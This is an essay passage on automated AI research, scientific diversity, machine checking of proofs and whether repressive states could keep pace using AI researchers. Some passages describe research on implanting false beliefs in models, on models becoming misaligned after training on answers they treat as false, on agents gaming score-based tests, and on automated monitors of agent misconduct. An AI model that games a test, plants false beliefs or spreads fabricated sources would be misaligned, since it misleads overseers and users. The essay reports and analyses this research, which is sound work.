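Bell Labs also relied on research done elsewhere. Its physicists used a theory of solids that universities had developed, and they built the first transistor from germanium, a material that a group at Purdue University had studied closely during the war.

Open publication later exposed the laboratory's worst scandal. Around 2000 the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön published a series of astonishing results on tiny electronic devices. His co-authors and managers noticed nothing wrong. In 2002 physicists at Princeton and Cornell saw the same random noise in graphs of supposedly different experiments, which they could compare only because Schön's results had been published. An investigation found misconduct in 16 of 24 cases.

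Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, was a much more secretive laboratory. By 1974 its mathematicians had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments. They told almost nobody outside the intelligence services. Academics in the United States independently made the same discoveries a few years later and published them, and an industry grew from their work. GCHQ's version remained secret until 1997.

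Sharing knowledge does not always help competitors. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents without charge. Economists led by Martin Watzinger found that this produced a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. AT&T still controlled the telephone business, so other companies had little reason to invent for that market. Publishing AI methods could have a similarly limited effect if only a few companies can afford the computers needed to use them.

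AI companies depend on open science, as Bell Labs did. Chesterman and Loy describe universities' disquiet when two DeepMind researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. But DeepMind had trained its system on about 170,000 structures from a public archive, which scientists at universities and public laboratories had built up over five decades. Companies also hire most of their researchers from universities. If cancelled grants mean fewer doctoral students now, AI companies will have fewer researchers to recruit in several years.

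## What automated research does to diversity and checking

AI companies now use the systems they build to do part of their own research, and the same systems write mathematical proofs, run computer experiments and review papers. Human science has depended on people who differ from one another to try rival approaches and catch mistakes. Copies of one model differ much less than people do, but machines can check some kinds of result more strictly than any human referee. The effect of automating research therefore depends heavily on which results machines can check that way.

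### What the systems can do

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work had reached AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

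These figures measure who does the work, not how good it is. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, so if Claude tends to overstate its part in a task, the raters may well miss it. Surveying people has problems too. METR (2026), which tests AI models, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, the wording of its questions and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

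Mathematics provides firmer evidence, because outsiders can examine the proofs. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released solutions by Astra, a model it had not yet released, to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the model with the mathematical arguments and the company's staff with helping to prepare the manuscripts. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out the same day that OpenAI had not reported how many problems it had tried without success (Willison 2026), so the ten proofs don't show how often the model succeeds.

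When OpenAI released the model in September as GPT-6 Astra, it said that Astra had solved or made "substantial progress" on decades-old problems in fields from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have also announced advances in mathematics.

### Strong engineering and weak judgement

Most research does not end in a proof. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, on questions whose answers no program could grade. They worked with two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One team had studied how to describe and control the personalities that language models adopt. The other had studied how to detect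 when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, rented processors, full web access and $3,000 to spend on the model. Members of the original teams then graded the agents' papers as conference referees would.

The agents did almost all of the engineering unaided. They searched the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Apart from fixing one software bug, the researchers intervened only to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for clearer writing. This surprised many of the researchers' collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered the question had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors.

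Both papers still failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personalities scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1. The agent that studied tables tried six statistics it had designed, found that they gave no advantage, and concluded that nothing inside the model would help. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. The agent that studied personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

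Two papers are a small sample. The graders may also have been harsh, because they had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that a machine had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews, along with the agent's paper from the project that is now public, so that other experts can judge for themselves.

They then repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, and software OpenAI had designed for it. This agent made nearly all the same mistakes. One run doesn't establish a pattern, but it suggests that a laboratory may not get two independent views by using models from two companies. Developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so the models may end up with similar weaknesses.

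Newer models may already do better. According to R&D World, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 per cent on a test of scientific tasks, against 24.7 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5. Anthropic has also compared its models with its staff at choosing the next step in a research session. The model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, gentic.news reports. But picking a good next step is easier than deciding, after several days, that the whole approach was a mistake, which the agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed to do.

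### More papers on fewer subjects

Scientists used AI as a tool long before it could run a project, so there is a longer record of how it affected their choice of subjects. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify papers that had used AI from their titles and abstracts. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts, and it found 310,957 such papers, 0.75 per cent of the total.

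Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Young scientists who used it were expected to become project leaders after 7.3 years, rather than 8.7. Teams that used AI were smaller, mostly because they included fewer junior scientists.

To measure the range of subjects, the researchers used software that gives each paper a position in an abstract space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew random batches of papers and measured how much of this space each batch covered. Batches of AI papers typically covered 4.63 per cent less than batches of other papers, and the difference appeared in more than 70 per cent of about two hundred subfields. The amount of available data explained where scientists used AI, but a subject's popularity and funding did not.

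The study also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited one another 22 per cent less often if that earlier work had used AI. These scientists seemed to crowd around the same popular work without looking at what the others were doing, unlike Polanyi's puzzle-solvers, who watched one another's moves. Hao and colleagues call such groups "lonely crowds".

The figure of 4.63 per cent compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. AI papers could cover fewer subjects without narrowing science as a whole if other scientists kept working on the rest. Science would narrow if the rewards of using AI drew people away from subjects with little data, such as the origins of natural phenomena. That may be happening, but this comparison cannot establish it.

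It is also unclear how much of the career advantage comes from AI. Ambitious scientists with good funding may be more likely to adopt a new tool. In tracing careers, the researchers also counted anyone who had published at least one paper using AI as an AI user, so people who publish a lot were more likely to be counted. If AI made no difference to productivity and every paper had the same 0.75 per cent chance of using it, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20 per cent chance of counting as an AI user, and one with ten papers a 7 per cent chance. AI users would still seem more productive on average.

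The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers had been similar, which answers part of this objection, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Most of their evidence also concerns older techniques that find patterns in existing data. An agent that can design experiments and collect new data might be useful in subjects those techniques could not reach.

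James Evans, one of the researchers, has warned that AI's efficiency could leave science with too few methods. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* lists remedies that include paying scientists to work where data are scarce and to gather new data.

### Mistaking a narrow search for a wide one

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that a community may not notice when it narrows its research. They thought AI appealed to scientists because it promised to overcome human limits on productivity and objectivity, and that this appeal would lead scientists to believe they understood more than they did.

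Crockett described three such illusions on the podcast Many Minds. People may think they understand something better than they do. For example, a biologist who can predict a protein's shape with software may think they know how proteins fold. People may also think they have searched more of a subject than they have, because they consider only the hypotheses their tools can test. And they may think AI makes their work more objective, although the AI's developers had to choose which data and assumptions to build into it.

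Messeri and Crockett feared that these illusions would hide the growth of scientific monocultures, in which a few methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the rest. A monoculture is less innovative and more vulnerable to error, because nobody is left who works differently.

Messeri and Crockett argued that there are risks but did not measure them. AI systems have since become able to test many more kinds of hypothesis, which could make a narrow search harder to recognise. The agent that tried six statistics and ruled out all others made the mistake they described, and it presented the result in a complete scientific paper.

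### A simulated monoculture

Shared advice can speed up science as well as narrow it. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin used a computer simulation to find out when the harm outweighs the benefit. In the simulation, 100 teams look for a treatment for a neglected disease. Each team makes 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a certain prediction method or a certain animal in its tests. The model scores every combination of decisions by how well they work together.

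The AI can advise on the ten computational decisions. In every round, a team copies the most successful team it is in contact with, asks the AI for advice, or changes one decision in its own area of expertise. It keeps the change only if its score rises. In the simplest version, the AI tells every team to adopt the computational decisions of the team with the highest current score.

Such advice can do harm even though teams are free to ignore it. First, finding out that advice is bad takes time. Suppose the leading team uses a method that works very well on large trials but badly on small ones. The AI recommends it to everyone, and each team with a small trial spends a round learning that it doesn't help, when it could have tried an idea of its own. Second, the advice may be good but not the best available. If every team adopts a fairly good method at once, nobody explores the alternatives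 that might have led to a better one. Zollman's doctors, who shared all their results, had the same problem.

The results depended mainly on how far the computational decisions could be separated from the others. In the main simulations, the value of each decision depended on ten decisions, including itself. When at least eight of the ten were of the same kind, computational or not, moderate use of the AI improved the teams' final scores. When seven or fewer were of the same kind, the AI gave little or no benefit, and heavy use did harm. On average, the AI reduced the diversity of the teams' approaches by 25 per cent.

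When the decisions were fully separable, the AI raised early scores by more than 20 per cent for teams with narrow and broad expertise alike. Narrow teams often kept a small part of this gain to the end, but broad teams often finished with lower scores than they would have without AI, because they could have explored the alternatives themselves.

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, the AI recommended the methods of a team picked at random from the top tenth. In the other, it worked out which single change would help the team that asked.

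| Advice from the AI | When computational decisions are separable | When they depend heavily on the others | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best team's methods, for everyone | Helps, especially with light or moderate use | Little benefit, and harm with heavy use | Falls |
| The methods of a random team from the top tenth | Helps even with heavy use | Little benefit, and harm with heavy use | Falls |
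| The best single change for each team | Helps, though slightly less than random advice when the separation is complete | Helps substantially | Holds or rises slightly with light use |

Only individual advice clearly helped both when the decisions could be separated and when they could not. But it depends on the AI knowing all of a team's decisions and how they interact, including habits that researchers have never written down. Teams also did better when they spent their own time on the decisions the AI could not advise on, which a laboratory could do without better software.

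The simulation is too optimistic in assuming that every team can tell immediately whether a change has made its research better. Real scientists often adopt a poor method and do not find out for years. The simulation is also too pessimistic, because the AI that gives everyone the same advice can only copy what some team already does, while a real system might suggest something new. The results still show that reliable checking does not ensure diversity, since the teams can all end up with a mediocre method even though they never accept a change that makes their research worse.

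### Proofs that a machine can check

The strongest case for automated research comes from mathematics. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its software accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A mathematician who has not finished a step can write "sorry" in its place, and the software records the gap. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten proofs in Lean along with a 249-page manuscript, and Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean versions contained no "sorry".

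Without such a check, even experts can be misled. In February 2026 OpenAI published a model's attempts at ten research problems that mathematicians had set as a challenge. *Our First Proof submissions* acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. OpenAI at first thought its answer to one problem was probably right, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues consider language models too unreliable to trust in ordinary mathematical prose, so they have the models write proofs in Lean instead.

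The number and independence of reviewers hardly matter for a proof written in Lean, because software checks it. Suppose each attempt at a theorem has a 1 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one valid proof, and the software discards the failures using almost no computation. Copies of one model are not independent, so the real chance is lower, and if they all share a blind spot they may never find a proof. The community would then miss a discovery, but it would not adopt a false belief, because the software rejects invalid proofs even when every copy rates them as valid.

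A proof checker can replace Popper's competing scientists in checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but it cannot check whether the theorem is the one people wanted to prove. For example, Goldbach's unproved conjecture is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. If somebody translated it into the proof checker Lean with a faulty definition that counted every odd number as prime, Lean would certify a proof of a trivial statement. A person still has to read the statement and its definitions, but these may take up one page when the proof takes up a hundred.

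Nor can the software tell whether a theorem is interesting. A company could produce thousands of correct results that no mathematician wants to read.

### Tests outside mathematics

Computer experiments offer a similar check if the aim is easy to measure, such as how fast a program runs. Agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models. In another project that Kirgis and colleagues list, a group of agents found better ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. In both cases a program scored each attempt, so the developers could run many agents and keep whatever worked. A score is less reliable than a proof because an agent may raise its score without solving the real problem.

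Machines could also make it much easier to repeat published work. Scientists rarely win prizes for checking others' calculations, but a laboratory can tell an agent to do it. In the NeurIPS experiment, the agents wrote code that reproduced every result in their papers. They also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. Human researchers who need publications have a reason to keep such claims and to hide or misrepresent data.

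An agent can repeat a study by itself only if the research was done entirely on a computer. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) points out that repeating an experiment in genomics, analytical chemistry or particle physics takes costly equipment, careful calibration and skilled technicians. An agent can recalculate a chemist's statistics in minutes, but it cannot discover that the sample was contaminated unless somebody prepares another one.

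Agents could help with neglected ideas too. An agent has no career to protect, so it has no reason to avoid a theory because an eminent professor dislikes it, as the biologists in the study by Azoulay and colleagues seem to have done. Kitcher's community needed competition for credit to keep 30 of its 100 researchers on the less promising method, whereas the head of a laboratory with 100 agents can assign 30 of them to it. But somebody has to decide to pay for work that will probably fail, and the agents must persist with it. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment faced no penalty for failure and had plenty of money and explicit instructions to explore, but still dropped their boldest ideas after a few weak tests.

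### Whether copies can review one another

As machines produce results faster, checking takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a result takes nine days to produce and one day to check. If machines make production a hundred times faster, the whole process takes 1.09 days, nearly all of it checking. Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, quotes a line comparing this to "adding lanes to a highway when the slowdown is actually caused by a tollbooth". Claude already writes so much of Anthropic's code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

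Companies therefore have a strong reason to let machines do the checking. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. By Raj's account, automated monitors screened every action and flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further review, and about 50 of those went to people. These monitors look for misconduct, not scientific mistakes, but reviewing research on the same scale would require a similar arrangement.

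The NeurIPS experiment gives some idea of how well this might work. Each agent could send its draft to a second copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and a review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. For instance, it objected that the agent had picked the personality traits most likely to give a good result. A copy can evidently find faults in another copy's work, at least if it has different instructions and did not take part in that work.

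However, both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Nobody knows whether this one would have recognised a good paper. The reviewer also listed fatal flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agent that wrote the paper treated them as about equally important. The agent answered serious objections with caveats when it should have started again. When a more lenient outside tool recommended acceptance, both agents gave that opinion too much weight. Machines can easily produce criticism, but a research group also needs somebody to judge which criticism matters and act on it.

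Human referees don't set a high standard. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Much of this disagreement is random, and a conference can reduce random error by asking more referees. However, adding more copies of one AI model does little to reduce errors that all the copies share.

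| Kind of question | What settles it | What more copies add | What a shared blind spot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this theorem true? | A proof checker | More attempts at a proof | They may find no proof, but false proofs still fail |
| Does this program run faster? | A quick test | More candidates | They miss improvements, or exploit the same fault in the test |
| Does this drug work? | A slow and expensive trial | More candidates and faster analysis | Laboratories spend years testing similar candidates |
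| Is this evidence strong enough, and is the question worth asking? | Judgement | More opinions of the same kind | They all approve the same mistake |

Most projects involve several of these questions. A mathematician who uses Lean still has to choose a problem, and a drug company has to choose a molecule before it can run even a perfect trial. As machines take over the quick tests, a larger share of what science gets right or wrong may depend on judgement.

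Researchers could measure how independent machine reviewers are by planting known errors in good papers, mixing these with unaltered ones, and having many reviewers examine them all. They would then compare how often both reviewers in a pair miss the same error when the pair is two copies of one model, two models from different companies, or a model and a person. If the copies mostly missed the same errors, a single human referee of average ability would help more than hundreds of additional copies. If giving the copies different instructions made them miss different errors, a laboratory could get much of the benefit of rival schools of thought from one model.

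Even then, the copies would differ from human rivals because, if they work as intended, whoever runs them decides whether they disagree and about what. A human critic can publish an objection that the head of the laboratory would prefer not to hear.

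## Could a closed regime keep pace with automated researchers?

A state that jails its critics and tells universities what to teach might no longer need the scientists it drives away if it had data centres that could do the work of a million researchers. That is about a tenth of the world's researchers today. No state has such data centres yet, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiment were still writing papers that experts rejected.

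In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) argues that automation could remove several of the advantages that have helped democracies outlast dictatorships, including innovation. If AI systems do most of the innovating, he sees "prima facie no good reason" to think democracies would be better at it. He expects the same in military research, where he thinks competitive civilian markets have given democracies an edge.

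Von Knebel is cautious about how large democracies' advantage in innovation was. He cites conflicting studies by Wang's, Gao's and Ahmed's groups, and he thinks the link between democracy and innovation is not well understood. This makes his prediction hard to assess. If democracies innovated more only because they were rich, then democracy gave them no advantage for automation to remove. If freedom did help, the effect of automation depends on how it helped. Machines could replace scientists who emigrate, but they may be a poor substitute for critics who can tell a minister he is wrong.

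### How fast machine research could grow

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates how quickly the supply of machine researchers could grow. It measures AI research effort by the number of people it would take to do the same work remotely. On the trends of early 2025, this effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year.

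They get this figure by multiplying two trends. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every year. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The computing power available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Developers could therefore run 25 times as many copies of a model after one year.

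Growth at this rate adds little while machines do a small part of the world's research, but once they matched the total human effort, they would soon do most of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think machines will probably reach that point within two decades, and they give a conservative and an aggressive estimate of growth over the following ten years. In the conservative one, power shortages have already stopped developers from training larger models, AI does not speed up its own improvement, and the other trends slow by about 30 per cent. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year. In the aggressive one, machines match human effort early, developers can still train larger models, and AI helps to improve itself, so effort grows 25-fold a year.

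Even at the conservative rate, a state that lost half its machine researchers would replace them in about five months, whereas German university departments that lost scientists in 1933 were still weaker decades later.

The estimate assumes that ten times as many copies do ten times as much research. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this reasonable but accept that others may disagree. If the copies share blind spots, useful effort would grow more slowly than the number of copies. An open country with enough chips would benefit from the same trends.

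### What extra machines can make up for

Economists describe the effect of research effort with an idea production function, a formula that relates new knowledge to research effort, efficiency and existing knowledge. One common version is:

New knowledge per year = θ × R^λ × A^φ

Here R is research effort, A is existing knowledge, and θ (theta) is efficiency, or how much a given effort produces. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much each additional researcher contributes when many are already at work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. λ is usually lower because some researchers duplicate others' work. The exponent φ (phi) is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if they leave only harder ones to find.

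MacAskill and Moorhouse use a λ of 0.75, at which 100 times the effort makes research only about 30 times faster. They cite evidence that λ is above 0.5, but it is hard to estimate precisely. They suggest it could be closer to 1 for machines. The most able people tend to go into research first, so expanding the human workforce brings in weaker researchers, whereas every copy of a model is equally able. But identical copies seem more likely than people to have the same idea.

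Suppose repression halves a regime's efficiency, and the regime starts with the same knowledge as an open rival. To make discoveries at the rival's rate, its R^λ must be twice the rival's. If λ is 0.5, this takes four times the rival's effort, because the square root of four is two. If λ is 0.75, it takes about 2.5 times the effort.

| Value of λ | Effort needed at half the rival's efficiency | Effort needed at a quarter |
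|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times the rival's | 16 times |
| 0.75 | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 4 times |

If its effort grew fivefold a year, the regime could increase it 2.5 times in about seven months. But if its rival added machines equally fast, the regime would still need 2.5 times as many machines as the rival to keep pace. To close the gap, it would have to add machines faster than its rival or use AI to raise its efficiency.

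The same formula gives a rough estimate of how far behind the regime would be in the long run. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures imply a φ of −1.4, which means discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates. This helps the country that is behind, because it still has easier discoveries to make. If both countries make all their own discoveries and expand their effort at the same steady rate, the regime's technology, measured by productivity, settles at about 75 per cent of its rival's.

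MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that productivity would grow by 1.25 per cent a year without AI. At that rate, the regime would be about 23 years behind. If AI made progress ten times faster, the regime would be a little over two years behind, but its rival would gain as much in that time as it would have gained in 23 years without AI. The regime could accept this lag if it mainly wanted better medicines than it has today, but not if it feared its rival's weapons.

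These results depend on the formula. MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider a harsher version, which they credit to Phil Trammell, in which some experiments have to wait for the results of others and extra researchers soon have little to do. Progress then depends on the logarithm of research effort. If the rival had a thousand times today's research effort, a regime half as efficient would need nearly 3,800 times as many machines as the rival to keep up.

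Extra machines also don't help in a subject the regime forbids everyone to study. Research effort in that subject is zero, so the formula gives zero new knowledge.

### Which losses machines could replace

Of the five channels through which repression can harm research, the loss of researchers is the one machines could do most to offset, though they cannot yet do so fully. Von Knebel notes that skilled people are still a bottleneck in AI development itself, so a regime would have to keep its AI engineers until machines could do their work.

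Automated researchers could make up for part of the lost productivity, because fear of arrest does not slow them and they do not lose collaborators to emigration. But in an isolated country they would lack new foreign results, as American biochemists did after 1914.

Forbidden fields are more complicated, because a ruler could secretly use machines to study what people may not. The Chinese Communist Party has long given senior officials confidential reports on matters that newspapers may not cover. With automated researchers, a ruler could commission a large study of unemployment or corruption without hiring hundreds of economists who might talk about it. But only a few trusted people could read the study, so few could find its mistakes.

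Automated researchers would speed up error correction wherever a proof checker or a quick test can settle the question, since these work the same way under any government. They would help less where the obstacle is political. Soviet geneticists already knew how to design a proper trial of Lysenko's methods, so an automated researcher that could design one in an afternoon would have added little.

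Machines could help put research results to use by designing products and running factories, but this alone would not remove the obstacles that Soviet inventors and managers faced. China removed many of those obstacles by allowing private business, without holding elections, and a regime with automated researchers could do the same.

### Chips, laboratories and favourite theories

A regime also needs chips to run its machines, and laboratories to test their ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite American figures suggesting that about 70 per cent of research spending goes on labour. They use this to split research effort into thinking, which AI can supply, and physical work and equipment. If the regime in the example has the same laboratories as its rival and can add only thinking machines, then with λ at 0.75 it needs about 3.7 times as many machines as its rival, instead of 2.5.

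Other countries can withhold advanced chips, as the United States already does from China. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and essential parts of chip production across democratic countries, to prevent an extreme concentration of power. But they also say authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster, because they can keep saving and reinvesting more of what they produce. A regime that did so might be able to build the additional machines it needed.

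The need for experiments limits progress in some subjects much more than in others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and slower progress where experiments are expensive or take years, as in particle physics and drug development. They think AI could reduce the delay by reanalysing old data, simulating experiments and designing better ones. An open rival could do the same, so these methods would not help a closed regime catch up.

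The regime also has to decide what its machines should study. Lysenko needed years and the help of the police to fill Soviet institutes with his followers, but a ruler could switch a million automated researchers to his favourite theory in a day. He would then be like the planner in Kitcher's model who assigns every scientist to the wrong method. Automation would make it easier to pursue several theories at once, but he would still have to let some of the machines try to disprove the one he favours.

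### What censorship costs a model

A regime would probably want its AI models to follow official doctrine, which might make them worse at research. But so far, censorship seems to have had almost no effect on models' general ability. The American company Perplexity retrained a smaller version of DeepSeek's R1 model to remove Chinese censorship. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* reports that the model's censorship score fell from 80.53 to 0.2 on more than a thousand examples covering sensitive subjects. The model scored 70 on a difficult school mathematics competition before and after retraining, and its score on advanced science questions went from 65.2 to 65.05.

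If censorship had been suppressing the model's general ability, removing the censorship should have raised these scores. But Perplexity was testing its own product, and mathematics and science questions rarely touch on politics.

Censorship may do more damage close to the forbidden subjects. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes asking the full R1 model to write code for 50 tasks while varying irrelevant details about the customer. Without such details, 19 per cent of the answers contained security flaws, close to the 16 per cent that Lawfare reports for a Western open model. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. The model also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, in some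 cases after planning the code in detail.

The Tibet figure is less reliable than it looks. CrowdStrike tried 121 descriptions of the customer, with 250 answers for each, and chance alone could easily make the worst of them look six percentage points worse than average. But CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong. It does not know the cause, but suggests that training in party values may have taught the model to associate these names with something bad, which then affected unrelated work.

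Not every Chinese developer censors its models as heavily as DeepSeek censors R1. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts used to study censorship in R1. It may have answered others misleadingly. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures. They found refusals or omissions across the board, mostly tailored to the provider's home audience.

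A ruler may want AI models to accept a false doctrine as well as withhold the truth. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes attempts to implant 24 false facts in language models. Models that learned the facts through further training usually used them in practical tasks, unless the facts were egregiously false. A model that had absorbed Lysenko's biology through such training might design breeding programmes around it.

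Training a model to repeat a doctrine it does not believe carries a different risk. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained models to give answers that the models themselves treated as false. When the training answers were mathematical, the share of misaligned answers, which conflict with how developers want a model to behave, rose from 4 per cent to over 60 per cent as the training answers became more wrong. The models' general capability hardly fell, and they still gave the true answers higher probabilities on multiple-choice questions. In a separate experiment with a single false claim, presenting the claim as part of a coherent story made the model believe it more deeply and behave better. A ruler would therefore have to choose between a model that did not believe the doctrine and might misbehave in unrelated ways, and one that believed it and did bad research wherever it mattered.

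Political training on one subject can also change a model's answers on others. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that after training on 200 right-wing but defensible answers about economics, GPT-4.1 gave different answers about race and environmental regulation. General reasoning again seems unharmed. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that two models with edited opinions scored close to the originals on common sense, mathematics and fact-checking. The edited models also supplied evidence for their new opinions, with named sources, which would make the falsehoods harder for a researcher to spot.

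These experiments changed a few facts or opinions, which is much less than rewriting a whole science. They also tested answers to fixed questions, so they do not show how well a model trained on a doctrine would do original research.

A regime could avoid most of these problems by giving the public a censored model and its laboratories an uncensored one. R1's written reasoning sometimes contains an answer that its final response omits, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two to find what is left out. The model evidently retains at least some of the censored information. But the regime would then have to decide which scientists to trust with the uncensored version.

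### Whether a central computer can know enough

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI could turn centralisation from a weakness into a strength. In his account, democracies usually outperformed dictatorships in the late twentieth century because they were better at processing information, while a central office could not process all the information it needed. AI can process enormous amounts of information in one place, and machine learning generally works better with more data, so a government that ignores privacy might gain an advantage. Von Knebel thinks superior information processing is the democratic advantage most likely to disappear.

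Harari's argument is convincing for information that a government can already record, such as the police data that helped Chinese facial-recognition firms. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, accept that AI may make such information easier to combine, but doubt that AI could replace markets in drawing information out of people. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, they argue that much of what people know and want is tacit, meaning that people cannot easily put it into words but reveal it when they choose between products at different prices. On a stronger version of the argument, the information does not exist until they choose. A planner with perfect records of the past would not know how much people will pay for something nobody has sold before.

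Goldstein and Salib also argue that competition drives innovation, because firms that stagnate lose customers to firms that do not. They add that in a market without failures such as monopoly or pollution, even a perfect planner could not make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. But that result is about dividing existing goods, so it does not show that markets are better at finding new ones.

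Goldstein and Salib's argument is weaker for basic science than for products. Nobody buys a theorem about prime numbers, and they acknowledge that most of the benefits of science go to people who did not pay for it, so governments may need to support it with subsidies, patents or prizes. A dictator also does not need prices to learn that his army wants a faster missile. He would need markets most to turn discoveries into useful civilian goods.

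Markets do not require democracy either, as China's private companies show. A planner could imitate part of a market by offering different versions of a product at different prices and recording what people buy, as online shops do. But without rival owners, nobody would have much reason to try a version the planner considered hopeless.

Economists could test how much tacit knowledge AI systems still lack. They could ask a model with complete past sales records to predict demand for new products, then give it the results of a small trial sale and ask again. If the trial hardly improved the predictions, markets would be revealing less tacit knowledge than Hayek believed.

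### What the ruler hears and believes

Central processing also fails if officials send in false reports. In 1958, during Mao's Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes. The government later revised the figure to about 200 million. Reports from more villages would not have corrected the error, because local officials everywhere had the same reason to exaggerate.

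A ruler can sometimes use machines to get information without relying on officials. The economist Luis Martínez compared countries' official growth figures with satellite measurements of their lights at night, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. A ruler could use the same method to check on his own governors. But satellite images cannot show why patients avoid a clinic or whether a new school curriculum is working.

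Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, think AI is more likely to mislead dictators than to inform them. A ruler may hope to use AI to learn what his subjects think without the risks of elections or open debate, but all such systems can be biased. If a hiring program in a democracy discriminates against a racial group, members of that group can protest and may get it changed, whereas in an autocracy the same bias may remain invisible, especially to the people at the top. AI can then undermine autocratic regimes by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

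The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how often AI misleads dictators in this way. Language models have also improved a great deal since 2022 and could now summarise millions of complaints for a ruler, though not the complaints that people were too frightened to make.

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* uses a mathematical model to explain how dictators lose touch with reality. Repression makes a dictator safer now but gives him more to lose later. He therefore chooses subordinates more for loyalty and less for competence, which makes wrong decisions more likely. Automated advisers might weaken this effect. A talented general may plot against the ruler, but if developers managed to make a capable machine obedient, he could get competent advice without that risk. He would, however, depend on the engineers who controlled the machine.

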